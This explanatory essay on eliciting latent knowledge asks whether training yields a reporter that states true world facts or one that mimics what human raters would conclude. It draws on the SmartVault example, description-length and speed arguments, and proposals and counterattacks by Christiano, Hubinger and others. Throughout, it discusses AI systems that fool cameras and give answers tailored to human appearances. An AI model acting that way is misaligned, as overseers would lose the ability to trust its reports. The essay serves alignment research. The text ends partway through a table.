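# Whether gradient descent favors learning world-state concepts or human-appearance concepts

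## Two rules that fit the same training data

Engineers train a neural network by showing it examples and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes, until its outputs match the ones they want. A formula called the loss measures the mismatch, and it is lowest when the network gets every example right. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, it calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. After many steps, the network has learned a rule for turning inputs into outputs that nobody wrote. The loss constrains that rule only on the training examples.

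Networks are often trained to match the answers people give to a question after looking at some evidence, such as a video or a piece of code. Two different rules can fit this data. One relies on a world-state concept, an internal concept that tracks a fact about the world. The other relies on a human-appearance concept, which tracks what a human observer would conclude about that fact from the evidence shown. The rules give different answers only when the evidence misleads people. If the training set contains no such cases, the rules are training-equivalent, meaning they give the same answers on every training example, so they have the same training loss. Which rule gradient descent tends to produce matters most for systems that have more knowledge than the people who check their work.

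### A vault, a camera and a diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of making AI systems safe, gives the standard illustration, a building called the SmartVault. The vault holds a diamond and has many sensors and actuators. Operating them together is too complicated for a person, so an AI system does it. The core of the system is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. The system tries many action sequences, scores the forecast videos by how good they look to humans, and carries out the sequence whose video scores best.

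People can judge little besides the video. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plan lets a thief tape a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens and then take the diamond. The predicted video shows a diamond on its pedestal, so the plan gets a top score. Yet the predictor must in some sense represent the theft. If the thief puts up a fake screen that will later rip, an accurate forecast has to include the rip, and it is hard to see how a model could forecast the rip without representing the screen. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses in its computation but does not necessarily report.

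Christiano and colleagues imagine adding a second output to the network, the reporter, which answers questions in plain language using the predictor's internal state. Its training data come from situations that people can judge with confidence. In these situations, the AI operating the vault is weak enough that humans can follow everything it does, and when it tampers with a sensor, the tampering is clumsy and easy to see. They hope that a reporter trained on these easy cases will also answer truthfully when a stronger AI does something nobody can follow.

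That depends on how the reporter arrives at its answers. To describe the possibilities precisely, the 2021 report assumes that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows that show which depend on which, with probabilities attached. The human's net might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a separate variable for what is at each point in space.

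A direct translator reports what the human *should* believe by mapping the predictor's variables onto the human's. It goes through the points, finds the diamond, and checks which of the human's options covers that location. A human simulator takes only the actions and the forecast video from the predictor, runs the human's inference on them, and reports what the human *would* believe. The table gives their answers to "Is the diamond in the room?" on a pair of cases that also appears in Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*.

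| Case | What the camera shows | Where the diamond is | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | Diamond on pedestal | On the pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| Undetectable tampering | Diamond on pedestal | With the thief | No | Yes |

A reporter of the second kind is useless for its purpose because its answer depends only on what the human could already see. Asking it adds nothing to watching the video, and the search for good-looking plans can still select one that fools the camera.

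### Why correct labels leave the tie in place

Write the training examples as x₁ to xₙ, the human's answers as y₁ to yₙ, and the loss of a reporter r as the average penalty for mismatch:

L(r) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(r(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Suppose every label is correct and the predictor understands every training case. The direct translator outputs yᵢ because yᵢ is true. The human simulator outputs yᵢ because that is what the human said. Every term in the sum is the same for both, so L is the same for both. More examples of the same kind add equal terms to each side, and a million of them are no better than ten. Examples of visible tampering do not help either, since both reporters answer "no" when a person can see that the diamond has gone. (A wrong label would break the tie, in favor of the human simulator, which copies the mistake.)

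The obvious remedy is to include training cases where the observer is fooled but the label is correct. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault, try to trick other people, and then label the result. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses a human could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign that anyone exploited them, and concludes that all is well. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the example wrong, so training penalizes it.

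But a slightly different reporter still matches the operator's labels. It reasons entirely within human concepts, but more thoroughly than any one observer, checking all hundred weaknesses. It still misses an attack that depends on a fact about transistors no human knows. Giving the labelers AI assistants further extends what they can detect, but a limit remains. So "a human would conclude" has to mean the best conclusion available to whoever produces the labels, and the data separate the two rules only where some label draws on more than that.

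Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a formal version of this point. They model training as a causal diagram with variables for the facts, the system's answer and the feedback from a grader, which is the person, model or program that scores the answer. Suppose the grader makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. They show that if the training procedure does not favor any of the agents that perform optimally in training over the others, it may return one that says whatever the grader would believe. In their example, a network trained on code snippets that an engineer has labeled accurately might learn to recognize working code or to predict the engineer's verdict. Only bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice would show which it had learned.

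The theorem shows that correct feedback does not guarantee honesty, but it does not give the probability of either outcome. Gradient descent favors some rules over others even when they fit the training data equally well.

### Inductive bias, counted in bits

A learning process's inductive bias is whatever makes it pick one rule over another when both fit the data. In a neural network, this bias comes from the architecture, the initial parameters, the details of gradient descent and any earlier training on other data. All generalization depends on it. A reporter that answers correctly except in the year 2022, when it says "banana", would also fit a training set collected in 2021, but Christiano and colleagues set such cases aside because they expect realistic training to avoid them. The human simulator is harder to dismiss because it is a coherent rule and, since the labels did come from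 people, arguably describes more literally how the data arose.

One way to model the bias is as a prior, a weight that each rule carries before any data arrive. A simplicity prior gives more weight to rules with short descriptions. If the shortest description of a rule takes K bits, its weight is proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, so that each additional bit halves it. The idealized measure of K is Kolmogorov complexity, which Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* defines as the length of the shortest program that produces a given string on a fixed universal computer. Once the data are in, the odds between the direct translator T and the human simulator H are

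P(T | data) / P(H | data) = [P(data | T) / P(data | H)] · 2^(K(H) − K(T))

With error-free labels, both rules predict the data equally well, so the bracketed term equals one and the odds depend only on the difference in length. A translator ten bits shorter than the simulator is favored by 1,024 to 1, and one a hundred bits shorter by about 10³⁰ to 1. If the simulator is shorter by the same amount, the same odds favor it instead.

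Under a simplicity prior, the two reporters are rarely equally likely, because that would require two long descriptions to match in length almost to the bit. Astral Codex Ten's suggestion that a system facing the tie might as well "flip a coin" therefore fits only a rare case. A person who puts the chances at fifty-fifty is mostly expressing ignorance about which description is shorter. The simplicity prior is also only a model of gradient descent, which does not calculate description lengths. A speed prior, which favors rules that need little computation, could rank the same two reporters differently. How closely either prior resembles what networks do is an empirical question.

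### Holding a concept and answering with it

In the tampering row of the table, the predictor represents the theft whichever reporter is used. A network can therefore contain an accurate world-state concept and still give answers that depend on a human-appearance concept. It may well contain both, since representing what people believe can help a model predict events that involve them.

A language model's internal activations can contain the right answer even when its output is wrong. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2024) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then fitted probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a network's activations. The probes usually recovered the right answer while the model was giving the wrong one, especially in the middle layers.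 Because the researchers deliberately trained the models to make these errors, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces this mismatch between activations and output.

Anthropic researchers found a related gap in 2026 without installing anything artificial. They asked models factual questions in a neutral setting, then applied pressure and looked for contradictions. These tests were part of a collection of about 200,000 labeled examples from eight model families. Under pressure, some models denied what they had just stated correctly. They failed to use a fact they had, though they may not have been predicting what a human would believe. Evidence that a network has the concept of the diamond's location is therefore weaker than it looks, because it doesn't show whether the network's answers depend on that concept.

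### Defaults, penalties and worst cases

Much of the 2021 report concerns penalties that a designer could add to training. In place of L alone, gradient descent would minimize

L(r) + λ · R(r)

where R is some measure of a reporter's complexity, running time or other internal property, and λ sets how heavily it counts. Because L ties, the reporter with the lower R wins. The search is for an R that reliably comes out higher for the human simulator.

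An argument that some penalty R fails applies to training without an added penalty only to the extent that gradient descent's default bias resembles R. The distinction between a designer's choices and default training is sometimes unclear. Weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero, and early stopping, which ends training before the fit is as tight as it could be, are design choices but also routine parts of training.

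A second misreading comes from the standard of proof. Christiano and colleagues work by playing a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a world in which it might fail, including how the predictor and the humans reason. The builder says what reporter would be desirable in that world, and the breaker replies with a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder may then try to show that the scenario is inconsistent or that training would find the good reporter after all. If the builder can't, the strategy is rejected. The bad reporter must understand the question, give an unambiguously wrong answer, and have the information that shows the answer to be wrong, but the scenario only has to be plausible. Christiano and colleagues say they do not expect any real network to match their Bayes nets.

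Christiano defends this standard in *My research methodology*. Most techniques for keeping AI systems from deceiving their makers depend on what neural networks learn and how they generalize, and he would like a method that works however those questions turn out. He describes one failure story in which a system hacks its cameras to show a convincing fiction. He writes that this is pretty likely eventually but far from certain, which was enough for him to reject the algorithm and look for another.

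Even if there are many counterexamples, gradient descent may still usually find the direct translator. When ARC offered prizes for solutions, it received 197 proposals and published counterexamples to the main families, which covered about 90% of the proposals. None of the counterexamples includes an estimate of how likely it is. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and an appendix to the 2021 report calls it plausible that a mixture of imperfect methods would work in practice on the more straightforward cases. The counterexamples can support the claim that no known method guarantees a direct translator, but the much stronger claim that gradient descent usually finds the human simulator needs other evidence.

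### Optimism about generalization

Before the report, Christiano described the simplest version of the plan in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. The plan is to train one system both to do a job and to answer questions about the world, using only questions that humans can answer reliably, and hope that it answers the rest honestly too. He calls the honest outcome the intended policy, which corresponds to the direct translator, and its rival the instrumental policy, which corresponds to the human simulator. After seven years of conversations with machine-learning researchers, he had the impression that a large fraction of those who are optimistic about alignment expect some strategy to produce the intended kind of generalization.

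There is a serious argument that gradient descent would favor honest answers because they take less work to produce. A system that buys a stock because it expects a merger already represents the merger. It only has to learn to put that representation into words, and it would do this the same way whether or not a human could have answered the question unaided. Learning to do it on easy questions would therefore also teach it to answer hard ones. The human simulator has to do more, because it sets aside an answer the predictor has already worked out and reconstructs, from the video, the opinion of somebody who knows less.

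The opposing worry is that the same predictor, if it makes money in a world full of people, must already be good at predicting what they think and say. Using that ability to answer questions may take very little further learning, whereas a translation from the system's own concepts into human ones might have to be learned from scratch. Changing the loss doesn't help much. If training rewards answers that people approve of, rather than answers that match theirs, the system could learn a rule that produces whatever wins approval. Either rule answers well only where people can tell a good answer from a bad one, and the honest reporter was meant to help with questions where they can't.

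Some of the disagreement is about likelihood. In *experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano proposed testing the matter on language models, and one commenter gave a negative result a probability of more than 80%. Christiano was more hopeful. He thought the bias that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, had acquired from its initial training on text was "fairly likely to be adequate", but he was much more skeptical about other domains.

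The same exchange exposes a weakness in the two-rule picture. Christiano suggested that if people check a model's answers for coherence from enough angles, the ways of answering that survive may be isolated from one another. There could still be many of them, and the question would then be whether telling the truth is the easiest to learn. The commenter doubted that the survivors are isolated, because the training data fits complete honesty, coherent but often inaccurate answers, and everything in between. Christiano replied that staying coherent under close questioning takes a lot of work, including a real grasp of what the terms mean to humans, so fewer intermediate cases are possible than it seems. Neither had data to settle the disagreement. The direct translator and the human simulator are best treated as two well-defined extremes, and a trained network could fall somewhere between them,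 honest on some topics and deferential on others.

The two camps disagree about which would be the smaller addition to a network that already contains a capable predictor, a connection to the facts or a connection to human opinion.

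## Which rule has the shorter description

One way to compare the two additions is by description length. The theorem of Friedl and colleagues covers only training procedures that are indifferent among equally capable agents, so it doesn't apply to a procedure that prefers the shorter of two rules that behave the same in training. Whether that preference helps depends on which reporter is shorter, and in 2021 Christiano gave arguments for each being the shorter one.

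The SmartVault report starts from the intuition that the direct translator has the shorter description. A human simulator runs a person's reasoning on the predicted video, so its description has to include the person's whole model of the world, with every concept, the relations between concepts, and a procedure for drawing inferences. A direct translator only has to specify which of the predictor's variables correspond to concepts like "diamond" or "inside the vault". It doesn't have to describe how diamonds, thieves and cameras affect one another, because the predictor already models that. Christiano and colleagues add that a designer could widen the gap by training a reporter to answer just one question, such as which locations contain diamonds. The translator would then need only a few concepts, while the simulator would still need the entire human model to answer well.

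Christiano had reached the opposite conclusion in a post some months earlier. His example is a model that sees a few days of video and answers questions about what happens next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. To do this well, the model must already model people, including those who wrote its training labels, so a human simulator can be little more than a pointer to one quantity inside the predictor, the answer that goes into the training set. The direct translator, however, needs rules that connect the predictor's variables to words, and the meanings of words contain a lot of incompressible information.

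### Whether the human model is already paid for

In the first argument, the human simulator's description includes a human model built from scratch, whereas in the second, the human model is already part of the predictor. The total for each reporter includes the predictor, so anything inside it adds equally to both and doesn't affect which is shorter. If W is the predictor's world model, the lengths to compare are K(H | W) and K(T | W), the number of bits needed to describe the human simulator H and the direct translator T given W.

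Which argument applies depends partly on what the predictor forecasts. Modeling human opinion is useful for forecasting a burglary but not much use for forecasting ocean currents. If the predictor and the reporter learn together, Christiano and colleagues think it almost inevitable that the reporter will reuse the predictor's model of people. They still build their main counterexamples around a reporter that models people on its own, because preventing the reuse wouldn't solve the problem, since even a human model built from scratch can be shorter than the translation.

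The translator might be able to reuse the human model too. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the problem with Christiano, examined this in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). He considered a network that deduces statements from a world model and then turns them into an answer. An honest version converts the relevant statements into English. A mimicking version searches for a statement of the form "the human answers *a* to question *q*" and outputs *a*. The mimicking version can treat *q* as a string of characters without knowing what they mean, so it is much simpler than the honest version if the world model isn't counted.

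But a world model with people in it must also hold a lot of information about how people use language. Hubinger thought it very plausible that the honest version could use this information to recover all of its extra bits. This could fail in at least two ways. The world model might represent people as networks of neurons, with no easy way to read off what a word means. Or it might represent their use of language together with their biases. The simplest way to extract the language would then be to copy their mistakes too, and the result would behave like the mimic.

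| Human model in the predictor | What the human simulator adds | What the direct translator adds | Shorter description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent; predictor's concepts close to human ones | A full human model and an inference procedure | A short definition for each concept | Direct translator |
| Absent; predictor's concepts very far from human ones | A full human model and an inference procedure | Long definitions | Human simulator |
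| Present, but its knowledge of language is hard to extract | A pointer to the predicted label | The meaning of the language, from scratch | Human simulator |
| Present, and its knowledge of language is easy to extract without the errors | A pointer to the predicted label | A way of reading off the language | Close to a tie |

A general preference for simplicity therefore does not settle the question. We can expect honest generalization on grounds of simplicity only if the first row describes real systems, or if the last row does and the translator has some further advantage.

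### A difference of nine thousand bits

Christiano put numbers on the case where the predictor contains people but the translator must encode language from scratch. Suppose the world model takes N bits, where N is a trillion, the direct translator takes 10,000 more, and the human simulator 1,000 more. These figures are illustrations, not measurements. The complete models then take N + 10,000 and N + 1,000 bits, and with error-free labels the odds are

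P(T) / P(H) = 2^((N + 1,000) − (N + 10,000)) = 2⁻⁹⁰⁰⁰

If training behaves like a simplicity prior, a 1,000-bit human simulator is favored over a 10,000-bit translator by 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ to 1, or roughly 1 followed by 2,709 zeros. The trillion bits that both descriptions share cancel, so a difference of less than one part in a hundred million of the total description makes the outcome almost certain. A similarly small error in the estimates could reverse it. If the simulator needed 11,000 bits instead of 1,000, the translator would be favored by 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1, and nobody can currently estimate either length to within ten thousand bits.

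### Making the translator pay for itself

Christiano attributed the translator's disadvantage to the fact that a model that includes it describes language twice, once in its account of how people talk and again in the translation rules. A model with the human simulator needs only the account of people, because it gets the language from them. He proposed reversing the order by specifying the language first and then inferring much of the human model from it. The translator would then save at least as many bits elsewhere as it takes to specify.

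For example, specifying one key out of 1,024 takes ten bits. If we already have a complete description of a lock that only one of the keys opens, "the key that opens this lock" specifies the same key with almost no extra bits.

The proposal attaches two reporters, called heads, to one world model. One head is a direct translator and the other is a human simulator. The two should agree on a training set where people answer correctly.

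1. The first stage specifies both heads and half of the world model, leaving out all the facts about how people answer questions. This takes N/2 + 10,000 + 1,000 = N/2 + 11,000 bits.
2. The second stage fills in the rest of the world model, including the people. Without any further condition it would take N/2 bits, for a total of N + 11,000, which is worse than either reporter alone.
3. The procedure rejects every version of the second stage in which the heads disagree on the training set. A human model drawn at random almost never uses words correctly across a rich set of questions. If the chance is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, picking out the right version from those that remain takes 10,000 fewer bits, or N/2 − 10,000.
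4. The total is (N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000 bits, the same as for the human simulator.

An explanatory post, *Understanding the two head strategy for teaching ML* (2022), puts the rejection step in a formula. Let *a* be what the first stage specifies, *b* what the second stage fills in, and G the event that the condition holds. The procedure draws *a* once and then keeps redrawing *b* until G is true, which gives the pair the probability

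p_G(a, b) = p(a, b) / p(G | a)

For a translator paired with a simulator, p(a, b) is 2^−(N + 11,000) and p(G | a) is 2^−10,000. Dividing the first by the second gives 2^−(N + 1,000). Two identical simulators agree whatever the people in the world model are like, so their p(G | a) is 1 and the redrawing doesn't raise their probability. A second copy of the same head adds almost nothing to the description, so their probability is also about 2^−(N + 1,000).

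Christiano did not expect the method to do better than this tie. The heads can always be made to agree by writing the translator's own rules into the part of the world model that the simulator reads. That takes about 10,000 bits, so agreement can't be much rarer than 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and the saving can't be much larger than the length of the translator's description. At most, then, the method can remove a bias toward the human simulator.

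Even the tie rests on strong assumptions. The labels must be correct, and the questions must be varied enough to expose any wrong account of language. Random human models must also be no better at producing correct language than random translation rules. If random human models agreed with the translator with probability 2⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰, the saving would be only 6,000 bits, the total would be N + 5,000, and the human simulator's description would be 4,000 bits shorter. Christiano mentions an extreme case, a world model that runs physics forward from the big bang until creatures with language take over. Such a model might produce competent speakers without using any bits to specify language.

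A simplicity prior could in principle find this compression on its own, but the resulting network would have to solve the second-stage search every time it answered a question. Christiano's procedure moves that search into training, where he thought it might be feasible.

To break the tie, he suggested labeling the data in two ways. In the simple process, a person answers the question. In the complex one, people collect more footage, compare many answers, get help from AI systems, and then decide. The training set includes some cases where the simple process goes wrong and the complex one catches the error, but the condition that the heads agree applies only to cases where the simple process is right. A head that copies the simple process no longer fits all the labels. If a head that copies the complex process takes 2,000 bits, a model that uses it for both outputs takes N + 2,000 bits. The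 translator paired with a simulator of the simple process still takes N + 1,000, so its description is 1,000 bits shorter.

This works only if AI assistance makes the labeling process longer to describe. It also fails if the complex and simple simulators agree so rarely under random human models that conditioning on their agreement also saves many bits. Christiano called the whole set of assumptions "somewhat-heroic".

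### Discounts for the human simulator

The procedure can also shorten the descriptions of models other than the direct translator. *Understanding the two head strategy for teaching ML* identifies the general weakness, which is that any condition saves bits if it is short to state, true of the correct world model and false of most others. A human simulator could include such a condition too. Hubinger looked for examples by playing an attacker against a defender, with the attacker trying to find a model that mimics people and has a shorter description than the honest one.

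The attacker can put the entire world model in the second stage, reject every version that contradicts itself, and answer by mimicking people. The defender can add the same consistency condition to the honest model, but the savings from consistency may overlap with those from agreement between the heads. If consistency already determines part of how people use language, agreement contributes fewer than the 10,000 bits the translator needs. Hubinger suggested conditioning in several rounds, starting with consistency, so that the translator's description could benefit from it, but did not fully work this out.

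A more damaging attack uses the training inputs. It requires the world model to correctly predict one half of each input from the other half. On real data, this condition could determine most of the world model, including natural language, and leave the translator almost no bits to save. Hubinger judged this problem probably the most fatal to Christiano's version. The suggested repair is to require agreement on all possible inputs, not just those in the training set. To use this condition, an attacker would then have to describe which inputs are real, which may take about as many bits as describing the world model.

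The repair leaves a loophole for documents with cryptographic signatures. These documents are easy to recognize, and a condition that applies only to them could still force the world model to capture how their human writers use language. Hubinger would close the loophole by hiding the training set from whatever generates the test inputs, which may be impossible in practice.

Requiring agreement everywhere also creates a new difficulty, because no person could answer some of the questions. The condition has to apply only to questions a person should understand, and the natural way to identify those is to consult the human model. An attacker can then supply a model of a person who understands nothing. The condition would apply to no questions, so it holds trivially and the translator gets no discount. Hubinger calls this problem "rocks for brains" and considers it basically fatal to the repaired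 version. A way out would be to specify, without referring to a human model, a class of basic facts that people get right, which Hubinger thought might not be very hard.

Two other problems looked more tractable. The second stage can save bits by modeling a world in which people never do anything complicated to predict. For example, nobody in the training data lives to be a million, so if the modeled people would never choose to live that long, the model can leave out how they would behave at that age. Christiano's remedy was to hold the translator's answers fixed while training the heads to agree, so that simplifying the world would bring no benefit. Hubinger found a way to express this as a prior, but it improved the honest model's position only by a factor of two, which might not be enough in severe cases.

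The saving also depends on how the world model divides between the stages, because the human facts must be in the second. Christiano's half-and-half split is natural if the prior penalizes the squares of the parameters, since spreading a computation evenly then reduces the penalty. Real networks may not work that way. Hubinger proposed an architecture in which either part could grow, with a penalty proportional to its size.

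These attacks apply to a prior that somebody would have to design, so they are not evidence that ordinary training produces human simulators. But they make the discount hard to rely on as a safeguard, because the designer would have to rule out every competing way to save bits.

### When the predictor becomes very large

The first intuition in favor of the translator relied on the assumption that a human model needs a long description. Christiano and colleagues reply that the length of this description is at least fixed. The human simulator's description covers the person's model, a way of doing inference in it, and a way of extracting the observations from the predictor. None of these has to get longer as the predictor grows, but the translator's description may have to.

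Christiano and colleagues give the example of a predictor that represents the world in terms of low-level physics and a person who asks how many people are in a room. If the predictor works with rigid bodies, the translator needs a rule for recognizing a person-shaped arrangement of them. That rule gets longer if the predictor works with molecules, and longer still with atoms and then fields. Eventually it becomes longer than a model of the human, even for a reporter that handles only one kind of question. Complexity penalties such as weight decay and early stopping then favor the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues say that the example isn't particularly realistic and that the physical world's finite complexity would eventually stop the growth, but they find it plausible that translation is already quite complex for existing deep networks. Whether real networks' concepts are that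 far from ours is an empirical question.

An appendix to the same report illustrates the idea with the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbors, and a dead cell with exactly three comes alive. The predictor uses these rules to track individual cells. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and they explain these counts with a short list of objects. One kind has size 5 and moves diagonally, another has size 13 and moves straight, and a catch-all category called "active" covers whatever grows and shrinks at random.

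The direct translator computes the probability that an object is at a certain place by adding up the probabilities of all the histories in which the matching pattern of cells appears there. It therefore needs the exact pattern for each object, and the list of patterns grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator needs only people's rules for how objects behave, which grow more slowly, so it is the shorter program when the objects are large enough.

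The example proves that the ordering can reverse, but the size of the patterns alone isn't enough to reverse it. A huge pattern with a regular structure has a short description, so the translation is long only if the patterns behind human concepts are both large and irregular.

In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* (2021), Christiano gives the same problem a general form. A person's world model consists of a set of possible histories, a probability distribution P over them, and a function O giving what someone would observe in each. The AI has its own versions, P′ and O′, over its own set of histories. A correspondence c maps the AI's histories to the person's. Given an observation ω and a question q, the two ways of answering are

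direct translator: Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

human simulator: Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

The first rule requires a description of c, and the second requires a description of P and O. When something corrupts the observation in a way that shows in the AI's model but not in the person's, only the first rule gives the right answer.

The two-headed method does not seem to help here. The correspondence c and the AI's world model together mostly determine the human world model, so specifying c could in principle shorten the descriptions of P and O by more than the length of c itself. But it would have to do this better than a plain simplicity prior does. If people formed their world models by searching for simple ones that predict well, a simplicity prior is already close to the best possible guide to those models, and there is no particular reason to expect a randomly chosen correspondence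 to match it. Christiano was not confident in this conclusion. He wrote that the argument "just doesn't feel that solid" and that specifying c, with some consistency conditions, might be a perfectly good way of specifying the human model.

Christiano also suggested that the right correspondence might be distinguished by translating similar states of the world into similar human descriptions. If hackers replace the camera feed with a flawless video of a cat, the human simulator reports a real cat, but if the hack leaves a visible flaw, it reports a hacked camera. The direct translator gives these two nearly identical states similar descriptions. Requiring similar states to have similar translations would therefore favor the translator, but Christiano could not find a way to measure similarity inside the AI's model without relying on the human simulator's mapping.

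### Using the translation to compress the predictor

The length of a translation might be offset if the translation also helps describe the predictor. A rule such as "the diamond is in the room if variables 38 and 187 are equal" works only for predictors in which those variables have the right meaning, so it carries information about the predictor. The human simulator uses only the video, so it works with almost any predictor that represents video in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalizing a reporter for working with too many predictors. This adapts the two-headed proposal so that the translator's bits help specify the whole predictor, not only the people in it.

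The penalty fails if the predictor is enormous but simple to describe. In a low-level model of physics, the same few laws govern every atom, so there may be very few bits to save. A human simulator could include a copy of the predictor's short description and give nonsensical answers whenever it is attached to a different predictor. It would then work with only one predictor and avoid the penalty.

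A predictor of our world is arguably not that simple, because it must also specify the starting arrangement of atoms, including those that make up people. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this helps the translator, because a human simulator compresses the human part of the predictor just as well. Any advantage for the translator has to come from the rest of the predictor.

They also suggest compressing the translation itself. A reporter could specify that diamond is something rare, hard and sparkly that occurs in the earth's mantle, and then search the predictor for whatever fits, instead of listing which arrangements of particles count as diamond. A few facts may be enough to identify the concept, and the other facts people know about diamonds would then follow as predictions. This could be much shorter than a full definition or a full human model. But the search has to exclude the human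 simulator's own concept of diamond, which fits the same facts, and it isn't clear that any short condition would exclude it.

### Whether the translation can grow without limit

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, pointed out that if a correct translation can be arbitrarily complex, eliciting latent knowledge looks intractable. Any training procedure searches models only up to some level of complexity, and the correct translator might always be more complex than that. Demski measures the difficulty of a question by adding a program's length to the logarithm of its running time. An agent has L-knowledge of an answer if some program gets the answer right in every state and has a total of at most L. With logarithms to base 2, a program six units long that runs for eight steps has a total of 6 + 3 = 9.

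Christiano replied that the translation's complexity has no absolute limit but might well have one relative to the predictor's. If it were always, say, 0.1 percent of the predictor's complexity, it would grow forever as predictors grew, yet learning both together would never be much harder than learning the predictor. He expects such a limit because he defines the predictor's knowledge as only those facts it uses to lower its loss. Reporting them then shouldn't take more complexity than the part of the predictor that uses them, plus an amount that depends on the human's model. Demski had assumed all along that complexity was relative to the predictor, so part of the disagreement was about wording.

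This reply depends heavily on how knowledge is defined. A predictor might represent the locations of the diamond and the vault walls without working out whether the diamond is inside the vault. That step is trivial, but people can ask questions whose answers take any amount of further work to derive. Also, once a thief has put a screen in front of the camera, the diamond's location may no longer affect the forecast. Under a strict definition, the predictor then doesn't know where the diamond is, and the limit would not cover the question that matters most.

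Even if Christiano is right about the limit, the translator isn't necessarily the shorter reporter. For a trillion-bit predictor, a limit of 0.1 percent still allows a translator of a billion bits. The human simulator needs only a human model, or a pointer to one, and neither has to grow with the predictor. A relative limit means that training could find a direct translator if something else favored it.

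### People with AI assistants

One commenter on the 2021 report questioned whether the human model stays fixed. The labels are supposed to come from people who have learned as much as they can with help from AI systems, and a larger budget for the predictor should mean a larger budget for those systems. A reporter that imitates these better-informed people would then have to grow as well.

One of the report's authors agreed that this could happen but expected it to matter more for running time, which a separate family of penalties targets, than for description length. However much help people have, there may be a limit to how complex their best scientific account of the world can get. The helpers may also share most of their parameters with the predictor, in which case describing them adds little to the description length. Giving the helpers many parameters of their own would avoid this,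 but training would take much more compute.

*Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* considers a variant in which the AI helpers also collect evidence, for instance by designing new sensors. If the helpers are as complex as the system in training and use all of that complexity to devise better observations, a human simulator has to account for what they would find, and the direct translator could become shorter. But the simulator may not need the details, because it could use itself as a model of the helpers and work out how a contest between them and an attacker would end. Even a very capable helper may also be able to do little more than build smaller and smaller cameras, in which case a fixed upper limit on what the helpers can detect would be enough. Christiano guessed that better observation either leads to sensors that no attacker can fool or gives the translator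 only a modest constant advantage.

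## Whether simulating human raters costs too much computation

The human simulator may be a short program that takes a long time to run. To answer even one question, such as whether the diamond is in the room, it has to work out what a person would conclude from the whole video, which means running inference through that person's entire model of the world. The direct translator looks up something the predictor has already computed while making its forecast. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered adding the reporter's running time to the loss, or capping it. If lookup takes much less computation than inference, a preference for fast reporters would favor honest ones even where a preference for short reporters would not.

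Inference takes a lot of computation because it requires searching for causes that explain an observation. Generating a possible world from a Bayes net is easy, because you can start with the causes and sample each variable in turn. The predictor does one search for every forecast. The human simulator then does another in a different model, and reuses only the video from the predictor's search.

### When looking up costs more than inferring

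The objection from large predictors applies to time as well as length. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables, answering almost any question may mean visiting so many of them that the total time is large even if each visit takes little time. The human's model does not grow with the predictor. In the Game of Life example, the translator has to match every cell of a pattern, so its running time grows in proportion to the pattern. Christiano and colleagues assume that people's observations get coarser as the patterns get larger, so human inference slows down less. Under that assumption, the human simulator is both faster and shorter for large enough patterns.

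This argument would hold if human inference took a fixed amount of time, but exact inference about the real world is intractable. For example, inferring the text behind an encrypted message would require breaking the cipher. A human simulator can only approximate, and its answers improve as it uses more computation. The translator starts from inference that the predictor, a much larger system, has already done. If someone hacks the camera through a software flaw and the predictor correctly forecasts a normal-looking video, the predictor must have identified the flaw. The translator can reuse that result, while a simulator has to search for the flaw among everything a person could think of. Larger predictors do more inference that a translator can reuse, so this advantage could last however large they get.

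The translator's advantage affects training only if the hard inference changes some of the training answers. If a question depends on an encrypted message, both reporters may fail to answer it, and then it gives the translator no advantage. If people can answer all the training questions with easy inference, the simulator needs only a small, fixed amount of computation, and a large enough predictor again makes the translator slower. Christiano and colleagues concluded that a designer would need training questions that involve hard inference problems. Translation would also have to be a more efficient way of saving time than any other change to the simulator. They could not rule out that such a dataset exists, and they thought this counterexample left "much more hope" than the earlier ones.

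If the predictor already models people, as a language model does, the human simulator can also reuse the predictor's work. It could look up the predicted opinion with about as little computation as the translator needs to look up the fact. The speed argument is therefore most convincing for predictors that forecast things other than human judgment.

### Putting a price on time

How much a speed penalty helps depends on the exchange rate between time and length. Let K be a reporter's length in bits, t the number of operations it performs, and λ the price of an operation in bits:

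cost(r) = K(r) + λ · t(r)

The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Keep the lengths from Christiano's bit-counting example, 1,000 bits for the human simulator and 10,000 for the translator, and suppose that the simulator needs a million operations and the translator ten thousand. The translator costs less when

10,000 + 10⁴λ < 1,000 + 10⁶λ

which means that λ must be above 9,000 / 990,000, or about 0.009 bits per operation.

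| Price per operation (bits) | Human simulator's cost | Direct translator's cost | Cheaper reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Human simulator |
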